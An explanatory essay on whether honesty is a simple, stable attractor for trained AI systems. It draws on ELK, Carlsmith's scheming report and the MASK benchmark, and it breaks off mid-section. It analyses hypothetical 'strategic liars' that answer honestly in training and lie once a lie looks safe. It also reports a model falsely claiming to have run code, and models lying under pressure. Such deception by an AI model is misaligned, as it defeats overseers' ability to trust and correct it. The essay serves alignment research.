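# Is honesty a simple, natural attractor for trained AI systems?

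## What it means to call honesty a simple attractor

Developers train a modern AI system with a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a network over a very large set of examples until the network's outputs score well. The developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Asking the system would be an easy way to find out, provided it answers honestly.

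Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, disagree about how hard it is to make a system honest and keep it that way. Some think honesty is a simple attractor, meaning that saying what one believes is a short rule and easy to learn, ordinary training rewards it, and a system that starts out roughly honest will settle into honesty. Others think a system that reasons well about how to reach its goals will sometimes find deception useful, so honesty will last only as long as something maintains it.

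### Honesty, truthfulness and self-report

An honest system says what it believes. A truthful system says what is true, whatever it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the difference into logic and added a third term for the link between belief and world:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

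An honest system that is also undeluded is therefore truthful, while an honest system with false beliefs states falsehoods in good faith. (A system that never says anything meets the first two conditions trivially, so the interesting case is a system that also gives useful answers.)

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates honesty without truthfulness with a football referee. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he passes on an offside call that happens to be wrong. He is honest because he believes the call, but the call is false. A referee who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes could be truthful without being honest. They correctly tell him that a goal was onside. He doesn't believe them but lets the goal stand to avoid a row, so his call is true even though he believes it is false.

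Friedl and colleagues define honesty a little more exactly than "says what it believes". They call an answer honest if it names the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed. By this definition, a system can always be honest, even if it knows too little to be truthful.

Accuracy and honesty also diverge when measured separately. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models a factual question in a setting that gave them a reason to lie, then asked about the same matter neutrally to establish what they consistently took to be true, and compared the answers. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models are now old, and the figures don't describe current ones. But they show why a rising accuracy score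 is poor evidence of rising honesty, though Ren and colleagues complain that developers have often treated it as evidence of that.

Honesty is harder to check than truthfulness, because checking it requires some way to establish what a system believes. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard partly for this reason. They also pointed out that if training rewards a system both for being honest and for asserting some convenient falsehood, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

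Self-reports, meaning a system's statements about its own actions, beliefs, goals or dispositions, matter most for the attractor question. They are often harder for an overseer to check than facts such as the capital of France. She often has no way to find out what a system would do if nobody were watching, or whether it took a shortcut that left no trace in its output. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that self-reports may be unreliable because standard training rewards accuracy about external facts but not about the model itself. It includes an exchange in which the language model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and stood by the claim when the user asked about it.

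That exchange alone does not settle whether the model lied. To give an informative self-report, a model must be both able and willing to report its internal states. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes that ability as still unreliable, and a system without it can be honest and still tell its overseers nothing useful. Some evidence suggests that models partly have the ability. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that fine-tuning had made more harmful described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The effect was clear in models misaligned through trivia data and weaker in those trained on code. Overseers worry about a model with something to gain from hiding the change, which would be a harder case.

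### One question, three policies

Suppose a coding assistant submits a program and a reviewer asks, "Did you really solve this?" During training, the problems are easy enough that the reviewer can always tell whether the program works, and the assistant earns a reward when its answer matches the reviewer's finding. At least three different policies (rules that map a system's inputs to its outputs) earn the full reward.

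A direct reporter says whether it believes the program works. A human simulator predicts what the reviewer will conclude after examining the program and gives that as its answer. A strategic liar has its own goal, such as getting its code into use. It answers honestly during training because it expects that the reviewer would catch a lie and that further training would then remove the goal, so it waits for a better time to lie.

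No question in training tells these policies apart. Harder problems do, if the assistant knows more about the program than the reviewer can find out:

| Situation | Direct reporter | Human simulator | Strategic liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can tell whether the program works (all of training) | The true answer | The true answer | The true answer |
| The program has a flaw that the reviewer cannot find | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes", if the lie serves its goal and looks safe |
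| The program works, but the reviewer wrongly thinks it broken | "Yes" | "No" | Whichever answer serves its goal |

The human simulator needs no aim beyond matching the reviewer, so it makes the reviewer's mistakes, in both directions. The strategic liar's false answers all serve its goal, and it might give none until a lie is worth the risk. An overseer who found one false "yes" could not tell from that answer alone which of the two had given it.

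The human simulator comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which contrasted it with a "direct translator", similar to the direct reporter here. Their example was an imagined security system that guards a diamond, where a thief might fool the camera as well as take the stone. As long as the people who label the training examples make no mistakes, the two policies behave identically in training. Christiano and colleagues thought it "not obvious which one gradient descent would find" (gradient descent is the standard learning algorithm, which changes the network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its error). Friedl and colleagues make the same point with a coding example. Even if all of an engineer's labels are correct, training leaves open whether the system has learned to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's labels.

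When several policies fit the training data equally well, which one a system learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to pick some solutions over others. Someone who draws a curve through five points that lie on a line will draw the line, though infinitely many wiggly curves pass through the same points. Neural networks have inductive biases too, and much of the case for honesty as an attractor depends on a guess about what they are.

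### Three claims in one

"Honesty is a simple attractor" packs together three claims, and each can be true when the others are false.

1. The simplicity claim: an honest policy has a short description, so a learner that favours simple solutions will tend to find it.
2. The reward claim: ordinary training pays for honest answers, or at least pays for them no worse than for the alternatives.
3. The return claim: once a system is close to honest, further training or its own reflection brings it the rest of the way, and brings it back after a disturbance.

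Even if the simplicity claim holds and the direct reporter is the shortest of the three policies, training can still drive the coding assistant away from it. If the reviewer sometimes approves broken programs, an assistant that admits the fault earns less reward on those programs than one that predicts the reviewer's judgment. Christiano and colleagues observe that a single human error in the data is enough to make training favor the human simulator. Reviewers who mark down bad news would have a similar effect, even if they made no mistakes about the code.

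The reward claim can also be true without settling much. In the example as first described, the reviewer never errs, and the honest policy and the other two all earn full marks because they give the same answers. This kind of reward rules out a careless liar but does not rule out a careful one.

The return claim is the most demanding, and it is what the word "attractor" properly refers to. An assistant might learn direct reporting early because it was simple and well rewarded, then go through months of further training on hard programming tasks that reward only passing the tests. Even if the simplicity and reward claims were true of the early phase, honesty might not survive the later one. Honesty could also be stable without being simple, if developers constantly audited the assistant and retrained it whenever it was dishonest. Such honesty would be robust in practice but not "natural",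 because the developers would be maintaining it.

### Where the basin comes from

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a process moves towards, and its basin is the set of starting points from which the process reaches it. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the bowl is the basin. If the basin is wide, the process can reach the attractor even from an inaccurate starting point, which is why the idea appeals to people who have to train a system without being able to specify its behaviour exactly.

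A popular version of the idea shows how easy it is to confuse truth with honesty. In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, the essayist Kevin Kelly argues that true statements support one another across the huge body of text on which language models train, while a falsehood fits badly with the rest. He concludes that the models have an attractor towards truth and therefore towards honesty. If he is right about coherence, we have a reason to expect models to form accurate beliefs (or beliefs that match the consensus, which is not quite the same), but not to expect them to report those beliefs when another answer would earn more reward. Kelly himself says that engineers deliberately chose to push models towards honesty.

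The image of a basin in AI alignment comes mostly from Paul Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility*. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an agent that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control. He claimed that a sufficiently corrigible agent will become more corrigible over time, and that corrigibility therefore forms a broad basin of attraction around acceptable outcomes.

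Christiano argues that an agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if training has slightly distorted its values, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so, he argues, errors shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others had pictured them on a balance beam with a fall on either side.

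Christiano counted honesty among the easy predictions because an agent does not need an accurate model of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had objected that this only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano answered that judging whether a given plan misleads someone is objectively easier than devising a deceptive plan, so a system that can do the second should be able to do the first. That seems plausible as a claim about ability, but an agent can predict that its overseer would object to a lie and still tell it. Christiano rules this out by further assuming that his agent acts on the overseer's preferences.

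He hedged the claim. He said that the argument mostly covers situations like those in training, that some small changes to an agent would still take it out of the basin, and that the argument was "not at all formal". He also excluded from the basin any agent that cooperates only as a means to its own long-term values, because a slight difference between its values and the overseer's makes the two adversaries. The strategic liar is an extreme case, since it answers honestly in training only as a means to its own ends.

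Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a basin of attraction does not directly apply to honesty. In his argument, the agent tends back toward corrigibility because it cares about what its overseer wants. A policy of honest reporting does not include that concern. The direct reporter will say "no, I didn't solve it" when asked, but its rule doesn't make it resist, or even mention unprompted, a round of training that is slowly turning it into something else. Developers would have to correct the drift by asking the right questions and acting on the answers, or the agent would need a broader disposition that includes honesty.

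Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* traces the idea of such convergence to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and lists three requirements for alignment, a broader disposition than honesty. The agent must be willing to change how it chooses between outcomes, it must care what people want while it changes, and its repeated changes must make net progress without taking it out of the basin along the way. For honesty, this means that a nearly honest system would have to see its remaining dishonesty as a fault, want to remove it, and be able to do so with human help. The second requirement assumes much of the alignment that the process is supposed to produce, as Dearnaley acknowledges when he says that the AI must be approximately aligned for the process to converge.

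A basin of attraction can also be wider in some directions than in others. A commenter on the post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guesses that the basin around human values is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Similarly, an honest system might tolerate large changes in its knowledge or manner but very little change in what it does when a lie would be both useful and safe.

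That last dimension involves consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their predicted effect on a goal. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) lean towards the attractor view, at least for confessions, which are second outputs in which a model reports where its first answer fell short and is rewarded only for honesty. They expect telling the truth to be easier than keeping up an elaborate lie. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute leans the other way. He expects that if deceiving people would advance a system's goal, a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will exploit that fact too.

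## The argument that honesty is simple to learn

A language model that answers hard questions well has already learned to form something that works like beliefs about the world and to put them into words, both of which are difficult. An honest policy only has to add the step of finding the belief relevant to a question and stating it as the answer. In the coding example, this policy is the direct reporter.

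A strategic liar needs the same link, because it has to identify its own belief to avoid stating it. It also needs a rule for when to lie. For the coding assistant, this means estimating whether a lie would help get its code into use and whether the reviewer would catch it. After lying, it has to keep its story consistent, since the reviewer may later ask how the program handles a difficult input.

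Training soon changes a model that always lies, even though its policy, "find the belief and say the opposite", is barely longer than the honest one. The reviewer can check every answer in training, so the model earns no reward. Only a model that lies selectively stays dishonest through training, and it needs a rule for when to lie, which makes its policy longer.

This argument compares honesty only with deliberate lying. The human simulator, a policy that predicts the reviewer's verdict, is also short and needs none of the mechanisms required for lying.

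### Weighing policies by length

Simplicity is usually measured in bits. A policy's description length, K, is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A simplicity prior gives each policy a weight of 2⁻ᴷ before training starts, so every extra bit halves the weight. In this idealised picture, training rules out the policies that give wrong answers and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The honest policy and the strategic liar both give all the right answers in training, so their relative weight depends only on the prior.

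Suppose the liar's description is 20 bits longer than the honest policy's. The liar's weight is then 2⁻²⁰ times the honest policy's, so the liar is about a million times less likely. The honest policy's length, K, cancels out, so we don't need to know it.

But there are many possible liars. One wants its code in use, another wants more computing power, and a third wants something no human would think of. All of them answer honestly in training. Suppose there are 2²⁵ of them, each 20 bits longer than the honest policy:

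| | Number of policies | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liars | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) | 2⁵ = 32 |

A learner that draws a policy at random according to these weights will pick a liar about 97% of the time. Similarly, if one person holds a million lottery tickets and 34 million others hold one each, she is far more likely to win than any other individual, but she will probably lose. More generally, if there are 2ᵐ liars and each is d bits longer than the honest policy, the odds are 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ to 1 in favour of a liar.

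The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines arguments of this kind in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). His "schemers" behave well in training to gain power later, so they closely resemble the strategic liar. He warns that even if schemers as a group have most of the probability, it doesn't follow that any given schemer runs a simple algorithm. In the example, the liars together are more probable than the honest policy, even though each of them is more complex.

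The group's total weight matters if training draws policies in proportion to their weight. If training instead reliably finds the shortest policy that fits the data, the honest policy wins by 20 bits, however many dishonest policies there are. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects in proportion to simplicity, but he thinks that a large group of possible schemers gives training more chances to find one with a very simple goal.

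The example also undercounts honest policies. A system can want its code to be used, or want something stranger, and still say what it believes whenever someone asks. If each of the 34 million goals were as compatible with honest reporting as with lying, there would also be 34 million honest policies, and the extra 20 bits that lying requires would again favor honesty. But an honest system with an unwanted goal admits to it, so its developers can train the goal away. The more thoroughly they ask about goals and train against answers that reveal unwanted ones, the fewer of these honest policies remain to offset the lying ones.

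The 32 to 1 ratio also assumes that the honest policy uses some of its own bits to specify honesty. Only about a million different strings of 20 bits exist, so 34 million liars cannot all consist of the honest policy plus a 20-bit addition. The numbers do work in a language where every policy has to name a goal from a long list, if the entry "no goal, just report" takes a little over 5 bits and each liar's goal takes a little over 25. In a language where marking a policy as honest takes a single bit, all the liars built on the same foundation could together at most equal the weight of the honest policy, because the weights of the options cannot add up to more than one. The ratio therefore depends on treating honesty as one option on a long list and not as the default, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

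### The choice of language

Description length depends on the language. Someone could design a programming language with a one-symbol command for honest reporting, or one with a one-symbol command for a particular liar. Theorists often set this aside because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when that constant matters. It could matter for a gap of 20 bits, which is less than three characters of plain text, because a translator between two practical programming languages can easily run to thousands of bits. An honest policy that is 20 bits shorter in one language may therefore be longer in another.

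K also cannot be computed in general. Finding the shortest program for a task requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually finish running, and no procedure can determine that in every case. Nobody has a value of K for the honest policy of a real network, and there is no agreed programming language for measuring it.

Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) the network uses to encode it. This measure is vaguer than K, but it matters in training because the network has only a limited number of parameters. A simpler algorithm leaves more of them free for other work that increases reward.

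Some evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions. Carlsmith cites experiments that Mingard discussed in 2021, in which networks with random parameters were more likely to compute functions that are simple by practical measures, such as how much a compression method can shrink them. One experiment used a small network that turned a string of binary inputs into a single binary output, which is very different from a choice between honest and deceptive policies in a language model.

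A theoretical result called the Levin bound also states that the probability of randomly drawing parameters that compute a function f is at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where c is a constant that does not depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to trivial, because one can always build a language from the probabilities themselves, giving likely functions short names and so making them simple by construction. He adds that Mingard considers the result non-trivial, but says he doesn't yet see why. Even at face value, the bound only limits how likely a complex function can be, and doesn't guarantee that a simple one, such as an honest policy, is likely.

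Carlsmith also doubts that a bias towards simplicity carries over from facts to goals. Simple theories of the world tend to be right, which may be part of why learning algorithms that favour them work well. But no fact about the world makes a simple goal the correct one. If training selected strongly for simple goals, whatever path it took, it might produce a system whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even though it was trained only to collect gold coins. He is sceptical of that prediction, and the same scepticism should apply to the claim that training will produce honesty because honesty takes a few bits fewer to specify.

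### Lying takes more work

Description length measures how much a network has to store, which is different from how much it has to compute each time it answers. One can be small while the other is large. A program that calculates a billion digits of pi is short but slow, whereas a table of those digits is enormous but quick to read. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the standard simplicity prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and he proposed a prior that takes computing time into account.

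Honesty has a clearer advantage in how much computation it takes to carry out. In Carlsmith's example, an innocent person who has to account for the night of a murder can just remember what she did, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. Carlsmith makes the same point about Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The villagers can reason straightforwardly, while a werewolf has to work out what a villager would think and pursue its own aims at the same time.

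Honesty's advantage in description length is less clear, because a system can work out at run time much of what it would otherwise have to store. A general planner with a goal and a good model of the reviewer can derive a rule for when to lie instead of storing one, and a capable system has both the planner and the model for other reasons. The extra description length needed for lying might then shrink to almost nothing. *Deception?*, a post on which biases would discourage deception, similarly distinguishes simple functions, which tend to generalise well, from simple programs, which may be more likely to be deceptive. Carlsmith describes the common summary that simplicity favours schemers and speed disfavours them, but doubts that the two effects are so separate, since the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own.

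He tries to put numbers on the comparison. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to conclude that it should behave well for now, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. To estimate the most a simpler goal could save, he assumes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal left out honesty would save at most 0.0001% of the network. The share of computation used for scheming is therefore about a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved.

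Carlsmith calls this estimate "very initial and hazy". He is unsure how it applies to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or that can remember an earlier decision to behave well. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers also has many more steps in which to do the extra reasoning. Both percentages are so small that other features of training, such as when the developers stop it, could easily outweigh them.

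The extra work of lying also falls mostly on systems that are already lying. During training, a strategic liar has no false story to maintain unless someone asks about its goals, but it does have to keep checking whether its opportunity has come. Carlsmith thinks this checking could take a lot of effort if developers set traps, and compares it to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep staging temptations. But the work gets easier as the system becomes more capable than the people it is deceiving, just as an adult playing Werewolf against children doesn't have to try very hard.

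Researchers disagree about whether speed matters much in practice. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a learner that favours both speed and simplicity would tend to avoid deception. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose conversations with its author shaped that post, is less hopeful. Carlsmith reports his view that larger models have more computation available for each answer, so they can run short but slow algorithms, and that developers keep building larger models. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers whether a sharp penalty on computing time could eliminate the extra thinking that deception requires. It warns that the same penalty might favour a human simulator over a direct reporter, because the direct reporter could take far longer to run.

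Developers could make speed matter more, for example by giving models less time or computing power. Carlsmith points out that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

Carlsmith's figures also raise a problem for the million-to-one ratio. A model that already has the concept of honesty doesn't need to store it again to aim at it, and needs extra bits only to point to it. Carlsmith estimates that picking out one concept among 2⁵⁰ takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, which he considers very small. Under a literal 2⁻ᴷ prior, however, 50 extra bits make a policy about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The ratios in the worked example therefore apply only if training is sensitive to differences of a few dozen bits in a network of that size. It seems more plausible that it isn't, in which case neither honesty's million-to-one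 ratio nor the liars' 32-to-1 ratio holds.

### Whether honesty is a natural concept

Another argument for the simplicity of honesty is that if the world makes some concepts easy to find, and honesty is one of them, then many kinds of learner should acquire it. This argument doesn't depend on counting bits.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the general claim the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) observes that only a small part of the information about most systems matters far away from them. For example, to predict how hard a gas pushes on a piston, one needs to know its pressure, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. He presents this as an empirical claim that researchers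 did not yet have the tools to test.

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that if a very strong version of the hypothesis is true, we might get "alignment by default", because a system that learned only to model the world would already contain a simple representation of what people value. *Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, proves several of the theoretical results behind Wentworth's programme but questions the programme's progress and relevance to alignment.

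Honesty looks like a reasonable candidate for a natural abstraction. Knowing whether a colleague generally says what she believes helps a great deal in judging how far to trust her next month, even without a transcript of everything she has said.

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares explains why he expects deception to be hard to train away. A commenter on the post doubts that avoiding deception is a natural category. The commenter argues that there are vastly more possible categories than any amount of training data could tell apart, so a learner can pick up only the few that are privileged in some way. Because people have failed to define deception precisely, the commenter suspects it isn't one of them. Another participant answers that nobody can define poetry precisely either, yet language models learned to write it. The first commenter replies that a slightly wrong concept of poetry does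 no harm, but a capable system with a slightly wrong concept of deception could do a lot of damage in the cases where the concept is wrong.

That reply has some force, but it is stronger against the rule "never deceive anyone" than against "say what you believe". To follow the first rule, a system has to predict what a particular listener will conclude from a statement in a particular context, while the second only requires it to compare the statement with its own belief. The second rule is probably easier to learn, but it permits statements that are sincere and misleading.

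### From knowing the concept to acting on it

Language models would probably have a concept of honesty even if Wentworth's hypothesis were false, because they learn from human writing, which is full of honest and dishonest people. Carlsmith builds on this in a later essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that models have to learn very early what people mean by words like "honesty", and that this makes the concept more likely to shape their motivations too.

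Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which shaped humans for reproductive success but left them wanting other things. Carlsmith thinks the comparison fails for honesty. Natural selection couldn't have made humans want inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives), because until recently no human had the concept. But an AI model acquires a concept of honesty long before its training ends, so training can use that concept to shape the model's motives.

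He immediately adds the main caveat, that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated to be honest. A strategic liar has to understand honesty well because it spends most of its time imitating it. For the same reason, experiments that find a representation of truth inside a model don't show whether the model's answers depend on that representation. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that current training methods produce quite alien motivations, even though models start out with human concepts.

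Once a model understands a concept, it may need few extra parameters to care about it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and passing beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once someone has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes a more complex mind than pursuing the other. By the same reasoning, a model that understands honesty could come to aim at it with few extra parameters, but so could it come to aim at almost anything else it understands, including goals that lying would serve.

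If two goals are equally simple, a model may be more likely to learn the one that comes up more often in training. Carlsmith suggests that concepts that are prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals. This would make honesty easier to learn if developers reward it often and consistently. It would also make "get a high reward" easier to learn, and that goal is prominent in every training run and does not always favour the honest answer.

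### Honesty as a rule about actions

An opponent might accept all of this and still expect honesty to be more complex than dishonesty. If a system already pursues some outcome, "achieve this" is a shorter instruction than "achieve this without lying", so honesty adds a clause. The argument started from the opposite premise, that honesty was the short policy and lying was the addition.

The most direct argument comes from a commenter under *Deep Deceptiveness*, who sees no reason to think that goals about a system's own conduct, such as "avoid being deceitful", are generally more complex than goals about outcomes. The commenter thinks some rules of conduct are probably simpler than many outcome goals. If training favours simple goals, ordinary training of a large network might therefore be enough to produce a non-deceptive system in some training environments. The commenter offers this as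 a possibility to investigate, and finds Soares's contrary view quite plausible.

They also suggest that a rule of conduct can sometimes improve performance. A child who wants the highest possible grades may cheat, get caught and end up with worse grades than one who wants high grades but refuses to cheat. The rule helps only while the child is bad at cheating, so a more capable system would have less to gain from it.

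Carlsmith describes what such a rule might look like in an AI. An agent with a prohibition on lying checks whether each action involves lying and refrains if it does. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it will tell over its lifetime. It would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant it would predictably tell five lies later. This rule is easy to apply because it requires no forecast of distant consequences. It is a real alternative to treating honesty as one more outcome to pursue, but the fact that it is short doesn't show that training will find it or that it will hold against a strong conflicting goal.

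### Reports about oneself

The argument starts from the claim that a capable model already has the relevant beliefs, which is most plausible for questions about the outside world. A model that has learned chemistry has beliefs about chemistry, and honesty requires only that it report them. But a model asked "Would you have taken the shortcut if nobody had been checking?" may have no belief about the answer, or only one it picked up from human descriptions of how AI systems behave.

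To answer such a question both honestly and correctly, the system needs an accurate model of itself, which adds to its description length. A stock answer ("No, I always follow the instructions") adds much less and earns just as much reward if the overseer can't check it.

A strategic liar, by contrast, needs at least some self-knowledge, because it has to keep track of its goal and of how being caught would affect it. For self-reports, then, the simplest policy may be to sincerely repeat whatever the model has learned to believe about systems like itself, rather than to lie strategically or report accurately.

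## Whether feedback on answers can single out honesty

A system can earn full reward for a stock answer about itself when nobody can check that answer. Developers could avoid this by training the system only on questions whose answers they can check, and hoping that it will then answer the others honestly too. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the obvious first attempt at eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows about things its evaluators cannot see. They thought it might work, because putting its understanding into words may be the most natural way for a system that already understands a situation to answer. But they found no argument that this approach would have to work.

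### Two ways to answer from the same knowledge

In the diamond example, one part of the security system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it must represent some of what happens off camera. If a thief is about to put a screen showing a fake picture in front of the lens, the predictor has to represent the screen internally, or it would wrongly predict that the camera will show the theft. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter has access to all of the predictor's internal workings.

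Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human evaluator each reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked variables that gives the probability of each variable's values when some of the others are known. The two nets can have different variables. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

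A direct reporter translates between the nets by finding the diamond among the points and giving the human value that matches its location. A human simulator uses only the predictor's predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude. Once the thief puts up the screen, the direct reporter answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Better evaluators reduce the number of questions on which the two disagree. For example, an evaluator could operate the vault herself, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool her colleagues, and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that copies a naive viewer would lose reward, but one that makes the best possible use of human concepts and checks for every trick a person might think of would still receive full reward. It would answer wrongly only when a trick exploits something no human understands, such as an unknown physical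 effect in the camera's transistors.

AI assistants could raise this limit by teaching the evaluators more, but removing it would require people to learn everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues think that might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

### Why simplicity and speed might favour the simulator

If both policies earn full reward, a simplicity prior picks the shorter one. The direct reporter looks shorter, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the direct reporter gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones, while the simulator's length depends only on the human model. For example, a direct reporter that counts the people in a room needs short definitions if its predictor tracks solid bodies, but much longer ones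 if the predictor tracks atoms or fields. If the predictor's concepts are different enough from human ones, the simulator could be the shorter policy.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imagined humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores people's rules for how the objects behave, whose length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be shorter.

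How much this matters for language models depends on how different their concepts are from human ones. If a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the translation between them is short and the counterexample is much weaker. But a model trained on human writing already has a detailed model of people, which a simulator could reuse with little added complexity.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, whereas the direct reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed. This advantage could disappear if the predictor were so large that looking things up was slow, while the training questions required only easy human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would give the direct reporter a lasting advantage, and left this as a direction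 for research.

They also considered penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its work. The direct reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has registered the theft, while the simulator seems to need the finished footage. But a skilled thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor could then predict that viewers will see nothing wrong before it can predict whether the diamond will be stolen, so a dishonest reporter could answer sooner.

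These arguments show that neither simplicity nor speed guarantees a direct reporter. They don't show that a simulator is simpler or faster in any real network. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the system, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed. Christiano still put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at about 50%.

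*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of entries to its contest on the problem, describes a later proposal that comes close to the idea of a basin of honesty. The proposal is to train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and to keep each reporter close to the one before. Direct reporting may be the easiest policy to learn while the predictor is simple. After that, updating the direct reporter might always take a smaller change than switching to simulation. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes smaller changes than abandoning it.

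The centre's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, different way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that had tracked cells might start tracking gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The new model might have little influence on the predictions at first, but the direct reporter would need a whole new set of definitions for it. Adding a human simulator for the new model might be simpler. The reporter would then answer honestly about whatever the system represented in the old way and simulate the evaluator for the rest. A system could gradually become dishonest this way even if nobody ever rewarded a false answer.

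### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues turned part of this informal argument into theorems. They represent training with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram has chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the system's choices, and utility nodes for the reward. An arrow from a chance node to a decision node means the system observes that fact before it chooses.

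The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question (Q) and a report of the temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃), and it chooses an answer (D). Whether the sun was shining (Y) affects the measurements, so an arrow runs from Y to each M. But nobody measured the sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to D or to the reward (U).

A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for them otherwise. Here the sunshine is latent for both the system and its developers. The difficulty comes from the developers' ignorance, because they cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they don't have. A system can also know more than its developers when both see the same data. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser scans, but if only the drone can interpret them, it will make much better guesses than the operator about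 nearby objects.

Friedl and colleagues keep two models apart: M\*, which describes how the environment really works, and Mᴬ, which describes how the system believes it works. In symbols, an answer y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ:

Pr(Y = y | what the system sees) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system sees), with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

A weather reporter that thinks sunshine 70% likely is therefore honest if it answers "sunny".

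They define an agent as a rule that selects a policy for each possible change in circumstances, and call it robustly capable if the selected policy always earns the highest expected reward. No real system fully meets this standard. Suppose the wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" every day, while the developers check answers against another station. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and the usual wind conditions.

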